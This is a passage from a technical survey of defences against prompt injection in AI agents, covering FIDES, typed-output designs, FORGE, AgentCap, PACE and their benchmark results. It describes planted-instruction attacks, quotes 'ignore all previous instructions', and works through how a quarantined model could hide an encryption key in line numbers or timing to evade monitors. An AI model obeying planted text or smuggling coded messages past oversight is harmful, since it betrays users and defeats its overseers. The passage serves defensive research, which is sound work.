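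The confidentiality policy alone doesn't prevent prompt injection. A planted instruction couldn't make the agent send the summary to an outsider, but it could still make the agent send B a misleading message. Used alone, the policy on consequential actions lets the agent send confidential material to new people if nothing untrusted influenced the decision, because the user presumably intended to share it.

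Under the first policy, FIDES would block the email to the false address because the address came from the notes and is therefore untrusted, but it would block an email to Bob's real address too. Under the second, FIDES can block the false address and allow the real one if the document's label lists Bob as a permitted reader but not the attacker.

However, Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with looser policies. These policies ignored the labels of the values in a call and considered only whether the decision to make it was trusted. They also allowed an email to go out if it passed either check. The planner's decision to email Bob was based only on the user's request, so it would be trusted, and FIDES would have sent the document to the false address. A company that wants protection from false data would need the stricter rule for recipients.

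### Tasks that need a look at the data

A task is data-independent if one sequence of actions completes it whatever the data contain. Formally, let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete the task when the stored data are d. The task is data-independent if the same sequence belongs to S(d) for every possible d.

Sending the three latest emails to a colleague is data-independent, because the planner can pass them on in a variable. Sending a summary of them is also data-independent, although a quarantined model has to write the summary. Bob's request is data-independent too, since the same five actions work for any document and any address.

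A request to create a calendar event if one of those emails proposes a meeting is data-dependent. The agent should do nothing if there is no proposal, so no single sequence of actions works in both cases. In FIDES, the quarantined model can check whether there is a proposal, and the planner then reads the yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a variable, which the planner uses to create the event. An attacker who writes one of the emails can cause a false event and choose its details but can't make the agent do anything else.

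One bit is not enough for a request such as "complete the tasks due today on my to-do list". The list might include almost any action, so the planner has to read it. If an outsider can edit the list, reading it makes the planner's context untrusted, and FIDES blocks consequential actions from then on. The user has in effect asked the agent to follow the instructions in the list, and no label can distinguish the instructions the user would welcome from those an attacker added.

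Costa and colleagues classify 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as data-dependent, but 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of those set in the messaging service Slack. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) write that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what its tools return, while FIDES lets the planner read those results and accept the restrictions that follow. Branches written into a plan in advance can cover some data-dependent tasks.

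### What an agent's choice of actions can reveal

FIDES guarantees a form of confidentiality called explicit secrecy, which rules out copying secret data into a place where outsiders can read it. Let g be the overall effect of any fixed sequence of actions on the stored data. Let d₁ and d₂ be two possible versions of the data that differ only in their secrets, so they look the same to an outsider. Explicit secrecy requires that g(d₁) and g(d₂) also look the same to the outsider.

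This definition compares the effects of one sequence on different data, so it doesn't cover what an outsider can learn from seeing which sequence the agent chose. Suppose an agent reads a confidential sales forecast and then opens one of two public web pages, depending on whether the forecast is good. It sends no confidential text to either site, but anyone who can see which page it opened learns one bit about the forecast. The order of actions, such as the order in which an agent pays five invoices, can leak information in the same way.

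A stronger property, noninterference, would also cover these leaks. Costa and colleagues considered it too restrictive, because in practice it would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had used a tool that might read secrets. They settled for the weaker property, as do web browsers and TaintDroid, a data-tracking system for Android phones. This compromise is reasonable if the agent's planner is honest, since leaking a long document through a few choices of action would be slow. But Garby and colleagues warn that a program that easily turns data into decisions can make such leaks efficient.

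CaMeL tracks some of this information, but Garby and colleagues found gaps. It can miss what a program reveals by not taking a branch. When a policy blocks a run, the block can also reveal one bit about a secret, and an attacker who can trigger repeated runs can collect many bits.

To close these gaps, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved that every program written in it satisfies a version of noninterference. They checked the proofs in the proof assistant Lean. The guarantee doesn't cover what an outsider can learn from whether a program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in this language completed about as many tasks as CaMeL running without its policy checks, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

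In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent's program had marked the file as trusted so that it could act on the contents. Without that step, the attack failed, but the agent also failed to complete the task with an unaltered file.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, planting attackers' instructions in the data the agent would read. They compared it with a basic planner, which reads every result directly. The table gives averages across the four environments. Utility is measured in runs without attacks, and the number of successful attacks excludes those the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored.

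| Planner | Policy checks | Successful attacks (GPT-4o) | Utility (GPT-4o) | Utility (o1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 152 | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| Basic | On | 0 | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 50.0% | 60.8% |

With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either planner, so the advantage of FIDES is that it completed more tasks under the same rules. It beat the basic planner by 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 16 with o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model.

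The researchers calculated that, with the checks off, hiding values lowered performance by 6.3 points with o1. The drop was 23.7 points with GPT-4o, which often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model properly. Kim and colleagues saw the same problem in PFI, where mishandled variables and badly framed questions to the quarantined model caused about three quarters of the 108 failures they examined.

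A user would also give up more than 6.3 points, because attacks still got through when the checks were off. Going from an unprotected basic planner to FIDES with its checks on lowered utility by about 23 points with o1. Utility fell only from 70% to 64.5% in the office tasks, but from 96% to 56% in banking, largely because many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and acting on it.

With the checks on, the basic planner did better only in the travel environment, by 73% to 41% with GPT-4o and 75% to 68% with o1. Many travel tasks use only tools that the policies allow even after the planner has read untrusted text, so hiding that text made the tasks harder without allowing any more of the tool calls they required.

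FIDES's perfect security score comes more from its checks than from hiding values from the planner. Without the checks, the planner could open any variable and continue, and FIDES let through about as many attacks as the 20 that got past a much simpler defence, which picks the necessary tools at the start. A stricter planner that could never open a variable stopped every attack even without checks, but it completed only 46.5% of tasks with GPT-4o, some of them by guessing.

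Two choices in the test favoured the defence. Costa and colleagues excluded three attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successful against FIDES with the checks on, because FIDES had blocked the action or the policy allowed it as harmless. This seems fair, but it makes the score depend on the researchers' view of what counts as harm. The second choice, which matters more, was to mark a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every place an attack in the test could come from. A company would have to label its data without knowing where attackers would strike.

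Other researchers have found a larger loss of utility. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a utility of 33.2% for FIDES's policy when a different system enforced it, compared with 62.5% for a policy based on where data came from.

### Fewer requests for approval

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that these comparisons are unfair to FIDES. An agent without such checks often has to ask the user before every consequential action, so its high utility depends on the user repeatedly giving approval. They propose counting only the tasks that an agent completes without asking. By that measure, with GPT-5, the basic planner completed 35% of AgentDojo's tasks and FIDES completed 57%. When both could ask for approval as often as necessary, the basic planner completed 72% and FIDES 79%.

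FIDES's planner isn't told the policies, so it may open a variable unnecessarily and then be blocked from acting. Kolluri and colleagues' own agent, Prudentia, tells the planner about the labels and rules and requires it to justify opening a variable before it does so. Prudentia completed 73% of the tasks without asking for approval. Across all the tasks they completed, Prudentia needed about 7 approvals per run of the benchmark and FIDES needed about 41.

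Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. But the user then has to notice anything harmful in the email before the planner reads it. If the user misses a planted sentence, the planner may act on it without asking again. The count of approvals comes from tests without attacks, in which approving was always correct.

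These designs also use more computing. With GPT-4o, the average cost of a task, depending on the environment, was 0.4 to 1.1 cents with a basic planner that tracked labels, 1.5 to 3.3 cents with FIDES, and 3.9 to 6.3 cents with Prudentia. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce the cost. In Kim and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, PFI took 63% longer than an ordinary agent and used 91% more tokens. A few cents is little to pay for a task that would otherwise need a person's attention several times.

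### What must be trusted

FIDES assumes that the user's request, the planner and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. If the user pastes an attacker's text into the request, FIDES labels it as trusted and the planner reads it as part of the user's instructions. A malicious tool description would have the same effect. The tools must also work as described, and someone has to choose suitable policies. The quarantined model does not have to be trusted, because the design allows for an attacker who controls its answers.

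FIDES trusts the planner, so it offers little protection from a model that is hiding something. If the planner wrote the Harrow ledger note using only the company's request and trusted records, FIDES would label the note as trusted and let through any message hidden in its wording.

Garby and colleagues' language requires less trust in the planner because it checks any program the planner writes. Even a planner controlled by an attacker can't break the policies, as long as its program doesn't mark untrusted data as trusted. Such a planner could still misuse any action the policies allow, including writing the ledger note.

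The labels may be the hardest part to get right. If the company marks all its meeting notes as trusted because they are on its own server, FIDES will show the planner their full text, including anything a visitor has added. If the company marks them all as untrusted, the strict rule for recipients will stop the agent from sending Bob his document until someone confirms the address.

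## Passing only numbers, yes-or-no answers and fixed choices

An opaque variable lets a planner use text without reading it, but many tasks require the planner to get some information from the text. For example, a bill-paying agent must distinguish an invoice from an advertisement to decide whether to pay. FIDES uses type labels for such tasks, but stricter designs limit the planner's outside input to typed messages.

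### Choosing from a list of actions

The simplest design only lets a model choose from a fixed list of actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this the action-selector pattern. In their example, a customer service chatbot can fetch a link to the customer's last order, or direct the customer to the settings page for passwords or payment details. The model matches a request in ordinary language to one of these actions, and software carries it out without ever returning the result to the model.

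An instruction planted in an order record can't affect a model that never reads the record. A manipulative customer can trigger only the listed actions, so the developer has to make each one safe for any customer to use. But the model can't respond to what an action returns. For an assistant that searches a user's files, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that developers would have to build most of the useful behaviour into the listed commands. The assistant would then lose most of the flexible searching that makes a language model worth using.

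The protection comes from keeping tool results away from the model, and a list of actions alone protects less. *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that generates no text and only picks from options supplied by the calling software. Unlike an action selector, Jev read untrusted tool results before choosing. In each of 510 cases, it could finish the user's task, repeat the previous kind of tool call or take the action the attacker wanted.

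Jev took the attacker's action in 1.8% of cases. The rate rose to 3.5% when the attacker could see Jev's reported probabilities and try 24 variations of the planted text. Adding the phrase "ignore all previous instructions" weakened the attacks.

About 17 of the successful attacks came from just 42 cases, in which Jev was already close to undecided or the attacker controlled most of what it read. In the other 468 cases, where Jev had clearly favoured a safe action and the planted text was only part of a longer result, only one attack succeeded. A developer who lists a dangerous action should therefore expect a model that reads untrusted text to choose it occasionally.

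### One answer for each document

In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model reads each document and returns a short answer in a fixed format, and a final step combines the answers. The invoice search described earlier works this way, with each model allowed to answer only whether a file contained an invoice. The final step can be an ordinary program that computes a result that a single false answer can't change much. It can also be a model with tools, as long as software first checks the format of every answer.

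Using a separate model for each file matters as much as restricting the answer format. If one model read 30 files and returned 30 yes-or-no answers, an instruction in a single file could dictate all 30. With separate models, it could dictate only the answer for its own file.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the pattern to job applications, where applicants can hide instructions in small or white text. Such an instruction can make a model overstate the applicant's experience, but it can't make another model rate a rival lower. They also apply the pattern to product reviews. Each model sorts one review into fixed categories such as "good price" and "easy to use", so an instruction planted in a review can do no more than a glowing review could.

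The separation also prevents the model from comparing files. A model given only one invoice can't detect that another file contains the same bill. To catch duplicates, the developer has to add a field to the answer, such as the invoice number, and have the final step compare that field across files.

### Four permitted types

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a general method. The quarantined model can send the planner only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. One message can combine several of these. The quarantined model can also fill opaque variables, so the method can handle every task the Dual LLM pattern can, as well as tasks in which the planner has to react to untrusted content.

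The Harrow invoice could produce a message with one field of each type. The table shows how many bits each field can carry if every value is possible.

| Field | Type | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | Whole number | 0 to 99,999 | 16.6 |
| Amount | Decimal number | $0.00 to $9,999.99 | 19.9 |
| Is this a bill? | Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Supplier | Fixed choice | 64 approved suppliers | 6 |

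The whole message can carry about 43.5 bits, and no combination of values forms an instruction to email the supplier list to a stranger.

Jacob and colleagues bar free text because an attacker can use it to write an instruction that a detector may miss. The fixed choices may contain words, but the developer has vetted each one. Only limiting the length of the text gives less protection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a coding assistant that sees outside documentation only as formal descriptions of functions, with names of up to 30 characters. They say an injection is unlikely to survive this, but 30 characters are enough for a short command in English.

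Jacob and colleagues also keep lists of values short. Computers store text as numbers, so a long enough list of numbers can encode a sentence, which a planner might decode. A single number without an upper limit can also have enough digits to encode a sentence, so a careful developer gives each number a range. An honest planner is unlikely to turn invoice numbers into letters, so this danger is remote, but the limits are easy to add.

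Software can enforce the format while the model writes. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes a feature that makes every answer fit a schema, the developer's specification of the fields and their allowed values. One way to do this is to exclude, at each step, any next token that would break the schema. The format then holds even if an attacker fully controls what the quarantined model tries to write.

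### A shopping agent and a scheduling agent

Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on two fairly simple agents, both running on GPT-4o. One was a shopping agent in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. A quarantined model scored each customer review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supported the product and on how relevant it was. The planner received only the median of each score and the number of reviews.

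The protected agent fully met 22.4% of 500 shopping requests, compared with 21.8% for the ordinary agent. When the researchers added a malicious instruction to one review of the right product, the ordinary agent turned away from that product 31.7% of the time, while the protected agent never did.

Using the median probably helped to some extent. Suppose five reviews have support scores of 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9. If an attacker gets the quarantined model to change one of the 9s to 0, the mean falls from 8.2 to 6.4, but the median stays at 8. An attacker who controlled three of the five reviews could set the median to any score, and the test did not cover that case.

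The scheduling agent exchanged emails with another person to agree on a meeting time. A quarantined model turned that person's replies into a list of one-hour slots from a fixed timetable, and put details such as the location in an opaque variable. The planner compared the slots with the user's calendar, then either proposed other times or ended the exchange. A separate model that had not read the replies wrote the emails.

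The ordinary agent found a suitable time in 90% of 100 exchanges and the protected agent in 91%, a difference that could easily be chance. When the other person sent planted instructions asking for the user's calendar, the ordinary agent revealed private details in 63% of exchanges and the protected agent in none. The test measured only leaks from calendar event descriptions. Someone who keeps turning down proposed times can still learn when the user is free, because the agent's job is to propose free times.

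### Fixing a bug without reading the report

Both of those tasks fit easily into a few fields, but repairing software does not. Anyone can report a bug in an open-source project, and an ordinary coding agent reads the report, explores the code and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. A planted instruction in the report can make the agent add malicious code to the patch. Jacob and colleagues' protected agent works in six steps:

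1. A quarantined agent reads the report and investigates a copy of the code. It may attempt a repair, but its patch never goes into the final result.
2. The quarantined agent sends a typed message with the kind of bug, the expected size of the repair and a list of code regions. Each region has a file number, a role (such as "suspected to contain the bug"), a starting line and an ending line.
3. A program replaces each file number with the file's path, using an index made before the run.
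4. A second agent, which has only this message and a clean copy of the code, writes three repair plans in ordinary language.
5. A judge, which may read the report and the quarantined agent's work, compares the plans two at a time. It returns only the number of the best one.
6. A trusted agent receives the typed message and the chosen plan, and writes a new patch on a clean copy of the code.

The plans can safely contain free text because the agent that wrote them never saw the report. An attacker who controls the judge can make it pick the worst of the three plans, but can't add a word to any of them. That choice carries at most 1.6 bits of information. The third step puts some text back into the message, so it is safe only if the attacker can't name files in the project.

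The trusted agent writes the patch from scratch, so the patch contains no code copied from the quarantined agent's attempt. If a stronger model's code is worth keeping, a trusted weaker model can instead edit that code before it runs.

Jacob and colleagues tested the agent on 180 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems from open-source projects. They used GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken. The planted instruction told the agent to create an unrelated file. The ordinary agent did so in 98.9% of cases, and the protected agent never did. The protection also reduced the share of bugs repaired from 68.3% to 45.0%, or 42 fewer repairs.

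### What the message leaves out

Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to how much the ordinary language in the reports matters. The typed message gives the trusted agent the bug's location and kind, but not what the user expected to happen.

Suppose a user reports that a program prints British dates with the month first. The quarantined agent can send the right file, the right lines and the category for language and region problems. The trusted agent still has to work out what is wrong with those lines, and code that prints the month first may look correct. Many reports also include a short example that triggers the bug. Without that example, the trusted agent may have no reliable way to check that its repair works.

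Jacob and colleagues expect stronger models to do better under the same restrictions, and a stronger model could infer more from the code alone. But if the expected behaviour appears only in the report, the trusted agent has to guess it. Software teams may also see a larger loss in practice than the test measured, because the researchers removed requests for new features. Those requests depend even more on the description, since the code to be changed may not exist yet.

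The researchers describe the 45.0% pass rate as substantial and compare it with the 48.0% that the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 achieved without protection. The comparison is rough because the 48.0% comes from the whole benchmark, including the feature requests, but it suggests that the protection reduced performance about as much as going back to an older model would. That may be a reasonable loss for a project that accepts bug reports from strangers and lets an agent change its code unsupervised. The protection is harder to justify if a person already reads every report first.

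The method also takes more work to set up and run. The protected system explores the code several times, while the ordinary agent explores it once. Jacob and colleagues had to do considerable testing on a separate set of tasks before settling on the schema's fields, and a different job would need a different schema.

### Letting the planner ask its own questions

A fixed schema works only if its designer knows in advance what the planner will need. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) let the planner choose the questions during the task. Their web agent receives placeholders instead of a page's outside material, such as reviews or comments. It can query a quarantined model about any placeholder and specify the type of answer. The answer can be a date or any of Jacob and colleagues' four types.

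In the British date example, a planner could send a yes-or-no question about whether the reporter expected the day to come first, and the one-bit answer would be enough. But the planner could send that question only after identifying the date format as a possible problem.

Letting the planner ask questions creates a new risk, because it could ask for the first letter of a hidden comment, then the second, and eventually reconstruct the whole comment, including any instruction in it. Nikolić and colleagues tell the planner not to do this. Their software also requires a minimum and maximum for every number, and limits the planner to ten options per choice and five questions about each hidden item.

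Five answers, each chosen from ten options, can carry about 17 bits in total, or roughly two characters of ordinary text. Five numbers with wide ranges can carry more, so the protection also depends on the planner asking for no more than it needs. The attacker can influence the answers but can't change their types, because the planner sets those before the quarantined model reads the item.

On ten purpose-built websites, three different models completed about as many tasks with the protection as without it. The median cost per task rose by 5% to 84%, depending on the model and the kind of task. About 15% of tasks cost less with the protection, apparently because it hid material that had distracted the model. In a separate test with planted instructions, an unprotected agent followed 17% of them and the protected agent followed none.

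The design did less well on GitLab, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Four of the 41 kinds of task failed because they required free text, such as a contributor's name or email address. Nikolić and colleagues got these to work by letting the quarantined model return text if the user approved it first. Protection for those tasks depends on the user spotting anything malicious in the text.

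### False answers in the correct format

Restricting answers to these types keeps instructions away from the planner, but it doesn't ensure that the answers are true. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that a deceptive bug report could still send their trusted agent to irrelevant code. In the Harrow case, even a quarantined model that no one has manipulated would report the false $4,840.

Some fields can make deception easier than others. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of a false bank account, which can redirect a transfer just as the false address redirected Bob's document. A bank account number can be a whole number, so a schema with a field for one would accept a fraudster's account as well as Harrow's. Replacing that field with a choice among approved suppliers avoids this.

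In some jobs, an attacker needs only one false value. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested models that read security logs, which attackers can influence through their own activity. The average success rate of planted text fell from 26.6% with a plain prompt to 11.8% under the strictest setting, which constrained the output. A successful attack on the model's recommendations could produce the verdict "no action required" during a confirmed break-in, and a fixed list of choices would not block it, because any sensible list would allow that verdict.

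How a planner uses the answers also matters. Nikolić and colleagues had a model play an attacker who could choose every answer, within the permitted types. In one case, the user asked the agent to invite a colleague to a particular project. The agent checked a list of hidden project names one by one, asking whether each was the right one, and acted on the first "yes". A false "yes" for a planted project was enough to make the agent invite the colleague to the wrong project.

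The researchers suggest asking about all the candidates and treating more than one "yes" as a sign of tampering. Under this rule, an agent looking for Harrow's bill would stop and ask if both the real invoice and a forged one produced a "yes". The rule fails if the forged invoice is the only one in the mailbox.

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, define a stronger property, which they call judgment integrity. Let q be the user's request, d the material the agent must read and J(q, d) the agent's decision. Let δ be an addition to the material that should make no difference to the correct answer. Judgment integrity requires, for every such addition:

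J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

The symbol ⊕ means adding δ to the material. For example, an agent that reviews a scientific paper should give it the same score whether or not the paper includes a sentence calling it widely admired. Qu and colleagues find that CaMeL does not provide this property, because it controls tool calls and the values in them but not the reasoning behind a decision. They consider the property unusually hard to guarantee, because the agent has to read the material that may mislead it.

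Even perfect judgment integrity would not protect the company from the false invoice. The definition allows relevant information to change the decision, and the amount on an invoice is relevant to what the company should pay.

The correct amount could also come from the user instead of the purchase order. *CapLite* (2026) describes a defence that accepts a recipient, account or amount only if the user's request states it. If someone at the company asks the agent to pay Harrow $1,840, no invoice can change the figure. But a request to pay whatever Harrow has billed contains no amount for the program to accept. The defence also doesn't stop an attacker from influencing dates and the wording of messages.

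### A secret in the line numbers

The bug-fixing agent's typed message contains no sentences, but it can still hold a great deal of information. The schema allows 52 kinds of bug, 3 sizes of repair and 8 roles for a code region, and the quarantined agent decides how many regions to list. Suppose it lists five, in a project with 1,000 files of 1,000 lines each. Each region then has a file number worth about 10 bits, a role worth 3, and two line numbers worth about 10 each, or 32.9 bits in total before rounding. The capacity of the whole message is:

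log₂ 52 + log₂ 3 + 5 × 32.9 ≈ 5.7 + 1.6 + 164.5 ≈ 172 bits

A single message of about 170 bits can hold a 128-bit encryption key. At the 3 bits per kilobyte that Roger and Greenblatt measured for paraphrased answers, hiding 170 bits would take about 57 kilobytes of text.

Describing the bug accurately uses many of those bits, so a sender that wants to go unnoticed has fewer left for hidden data. Suppose all five regions have to be right, but the quarantined agent can shift each starting and ending line among eight plausible positions. The ten line numbers can then carry 30 hidden bits, so sending the key would take five messages. If only one region has to be right, the other four can carry up to about 132 bits, enough to send the whole key in one message.

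This capacity is of little use to an outsider who plants text in a bug report, because an honest trusted agent would treat the line numbers only as line numbers. It matters if the quarantined model is hiding information in its output and the recipient knows the code, as another copy of the same model might. Restricting the output to fixed types blocks instructions but not coded messages. The typed output would also be risky as training data, since training on lists of numbers has passed on a teacher model's preference for owls.

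A program can remove some of this freedom without reading the report. Sorting the five regions by file and line number removes about 7 bits, as sorting the five payments did. Rounding every line number to the nearest ten removes another 33, but gives the trusted agent slightly less precise directions. About 130 bits remain.

Some channels lie outside the message. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, lists the time between calls, the length of an output and whether the model makes a call. Its remedies include sending requests in batches at fixed times and padding outputs to a standard size. The design aims to make these channels narrow enough to monitor, on the grounds that no one can close them completely.

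Monitoring these restricted outputs requires a running total of the information they could leak. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) argues that claims about a hidden channel must state its capacity, and describes a monitor that keeps a ledger of how much information could have leaked. Even at 30 bits per message, a project that handles 100 bug reports a month would let through up to 3,000 bits a month, enough for 23 128-bit encryption keys.

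## Rules outside the model that decide on each tool call

Opaque variables and typed messages protect an agent by limiting what its planner reads. Another approach lets the model read everything, but a separate program allows or blocks each tool call before it runs. The program applies the same rules whether the model followed a planted instruction or made a mistake. The approved-payee list in the Harrow example is a very simple version of this approach.

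A payee list applies to each call separately. But whether an email is harmless often depends on what the agent read before writing it, so newer systems also record what led to each call.

### From a vendor's document to a blocked email

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues present one such system, FORGE, in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. It records the agent's history as an event graph, in which each event is a message, a tool call or a tool result. An arrow between two events means that the later one may depend on the earlier one. In the researchers' example, a user asks for a summary of an outside vendor's document, which contains a planted instruction to send internal data to a stranger:

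- v1: The user asks for the summary.
- v2: The agent requests the vendor's document.
- v3: The file system returns it, with the planted instruction.
- v4: The agent requests a sensitive internal file.
- v5: The file system returns that file.
- v6: The agent tries to send an email to an outside address.

The main path through the graph is v1 → v2 → v3 → v4 → v5 → v6. Another arrow runs directly from v3 to v6, because the model still had the vendor's document in its context when it wrote the email.

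FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a language of if-then rules that programmers first used to query databases. In simplified form, with ← meaning "if", the rules for this example are:

```
Tainted(e)   ← e is untrusted input
Tainted(e)   ← e depends on f, and Tainted(f)
HasSecret(e) ← e is sensitive input
HasSecret(e) ← e depends on f, and HasSecret(f)
Deny(a)      ← a sends data outside, Tainted(a), and HasSecret(a)
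```

The rules that contain f are recursive, so they carry a label along a chain of any length. "Tainted" starts at v3 and spreads to v4, v5 and v6. "HasSecret" starts at v5 and spreads to v6. The email has both labels and is going outside, so FORGE blocks it and sends the agent the reason.

The researchers ran a similar attack five times on GPT-4.1 mini, a small older model. With only a written instruction not to leak data, the agent sent secret merger plans to the attacker every time. With FORGE, it never sent them and still completed a legitimate email task in all five trials.

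The Deny rule is narrow, so an operator needs a rule for each kind of harm. The Deny rule would let the agent email the sensitive file to an outsider if nothing untrusted had influenced the email, and it would not stop the agent from following a planted instruction to make a payment.

The same graph can enforce the order of steps. For example, a coding agent may publish its code only after a security scan has covered every recent edit. A scan run before the last edit doesn't count, because it doesn't depend on that edit.

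### Rules about the context and rules about each value

Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to compare two policies on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The policy from FIDES blocks consequential calls once the agent's context contains untrusted text, while a provenance policy checks where the individual values in a call came from. Every agent in the table also used a simple defence built into AgentDojo, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. With the tool filter, a model uses the request to choose which tools to permit before the work starts.

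| Added defence | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| Provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The provenance policy completed nearly twice as many tasks as the FIDES policy, with about the same security. Suppose a user asks an agent to read a web page and email a summary to a colleague, and includes the colleague's address in the request. Reading the page makes the context untrusted, so a rule that checks the whole context blocks the email, while a rule that checks the recipient allows it because the address came from the user. The summary may still contain false information from the page.

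The provenance policy also requires the user to have asked for the kind of action, such as a deletion, and it checks the target. A request to delete the largest file does not include the file's name, so FORGE itself finds the largest file in the listing and compares it with the agent's choice. If the agent lists the files again after the deletion, the next file becomes the largest. A search that returns only the attacker's file also makes that file the largest. To prevent both errors, FORGE blocks the deletion if a different file is the largest in any listing the agent has seen.

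The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES as a complete system because the test used AgentDojo's ordinary agent instead of FIDES's own planner. The ordinary agent reads every tool result, so it lacks the hidden variables that help FIDES's planner complete more tasks under the same checks.

The provenance policy still reduced utility by 21 percentage points compared with repeating the request alone. It refused at least one call in 151 of the 485 runs without attacks, and the agent completed the task in 36 of those 151 runs. The tool filter kept more utility but let through more than three times as many attacks, so the better choice depends on how much damage one bad call could do.

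Refusals can also help an agent that is making mistakes. On τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, Palumbo and colleagues turned an airline's written rules into Datalog. The average success rate of three more recent models rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. FORGE blocked errors such as adding bags the customer had not requested and explained why, so the agent could correct the call.

### A signed permission for each call

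FORGE decides on a call and then releases or blocks it. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, separate the decision from its enforcement. Their policy engine issues a capability in the form of a token, a small signed file, and a gateway in front of the tools accepts only calls that come with a valid token. The engine issues one only if all of these conditions hold:

- The engine has not suspended the agent.
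- The requested permission is in the policy's catalogue.
- Protected values, such as a payment's recipient, have support from a trusted source.
- The policy allows the purpose that the agent has declared.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent already holds any permissions that this one requires.
- The new permission would not complete a forbidden combination, such as access to sensitive data together with a way to send it out.

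The model declares the purpose itself, so a manipulated model can declare a false one. The declaration only prevents the agent from using a permission for a purpose other than the one it was issued for.

In the example banking policy, a payment token expires after 30 seconds and can be used for one call. The gateway checks the signature, the expiry time, the remaining number of calls and whether the engine has revoked the token. It also checks that the right agent is presenting the token for the right action and resource. An agent can pass a permission to a helper agent, but the helper's version can't last longer or allow more calls than the original.

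Tokens are most useful when the tools run on other machines or several agents share a job, since the gateway can verify the signature without contacting the engine. They add less if one program both makes the decision and runs the tool. The token doesn't list the payment's recipient or amount. The engine checks the recipient when it issues the token, and the software between the agent and the gateway must forward the same call unchanged.

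On AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. Utility without attacks fell by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points, respectively. This looks like a much smaller loss than FORGE's, but the test set-ups differed. Attacks on unprotected GPT-4o succeeded 25.2% of the time in FORGE's tests, compared with 45.6% in AgentCap's. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each condition only once. They fixed the policies before testing but wrote them knowing the benchmark's user tasks, whereas a company can't know its employees' future requests as fully.

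In the researchers' tests of the trust score, the legitimate request in every trial went through, but an attacker who can't steal money might still be able to provoke refusals until the agent can no longer pay anyone. The score starts at 0.8, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.7, so three refusals reduce it to 0.274 and the engine suspends the agent. The example policy requires a score of 0.8 for payments. After a single refusal, the agent would need 79 normal actions to return to that level, because each one closes only 1% of the remaining distance to 1.

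### Cutting off influence or checking the effect

A program could also try to repair a suspicious call. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies two checks just before a tool runs. The first searches the event graph for paths from untrusted or secret data to a harmful effect and finds the minimum cut that would block them. The second compares the call's concrete effects with the permissions that follow from the user's request.

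The cheapest cut is either to block the whole call or to remove every value through which the influence arrives:

cost of cut = min(cost of blocking, total cost of removing the affected values)

If blocking a call carries a penalty of 5 and removing each of two affected values carries a penalty of 1, removing the values has the lower total penalty. But PACE may remove them only if that ends the influence. A planted instruction may have caused the model to propose a payment in the first place, and blanking out the payment's note would not change that. PACE treats this kind of influence as present unless the operator has declared otherwise, so in most cases it blocks the call.

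On a sample of AgentDojo cases with the open model Qwen-3.8-27B, the path check alone reduced attack success from 37.4% to zero, but it also reduced utility from 76.8% to 13.6%. The effect check alone also stopped every attack and kept utility at 64.6%. The full system, which can restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check approves it, reached 67.2% utility. Restored calls lose the path check's guarantee. Li and colleagues prove their strongest results for a stricter version that never restores calls, but they tested only the version that does.

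That version had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons with other defences and tied for the lowest in 14. On the full AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-5.6 Luna, the success rate of the worst group of attacks fell from 100% to 8.1%, while utility fell from 73.8% to 72.1%. Results were weaker on a strengthened version of InjecAgent, another injection benchmark, where 30.8% of attacks on the same model still succeeded. Utility dropped by at most three points on the full benchmarks, but it fell from 66.7% to 33.3% on a sample from another benchmark, AgentDyn.

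### Which layers rebuild the call

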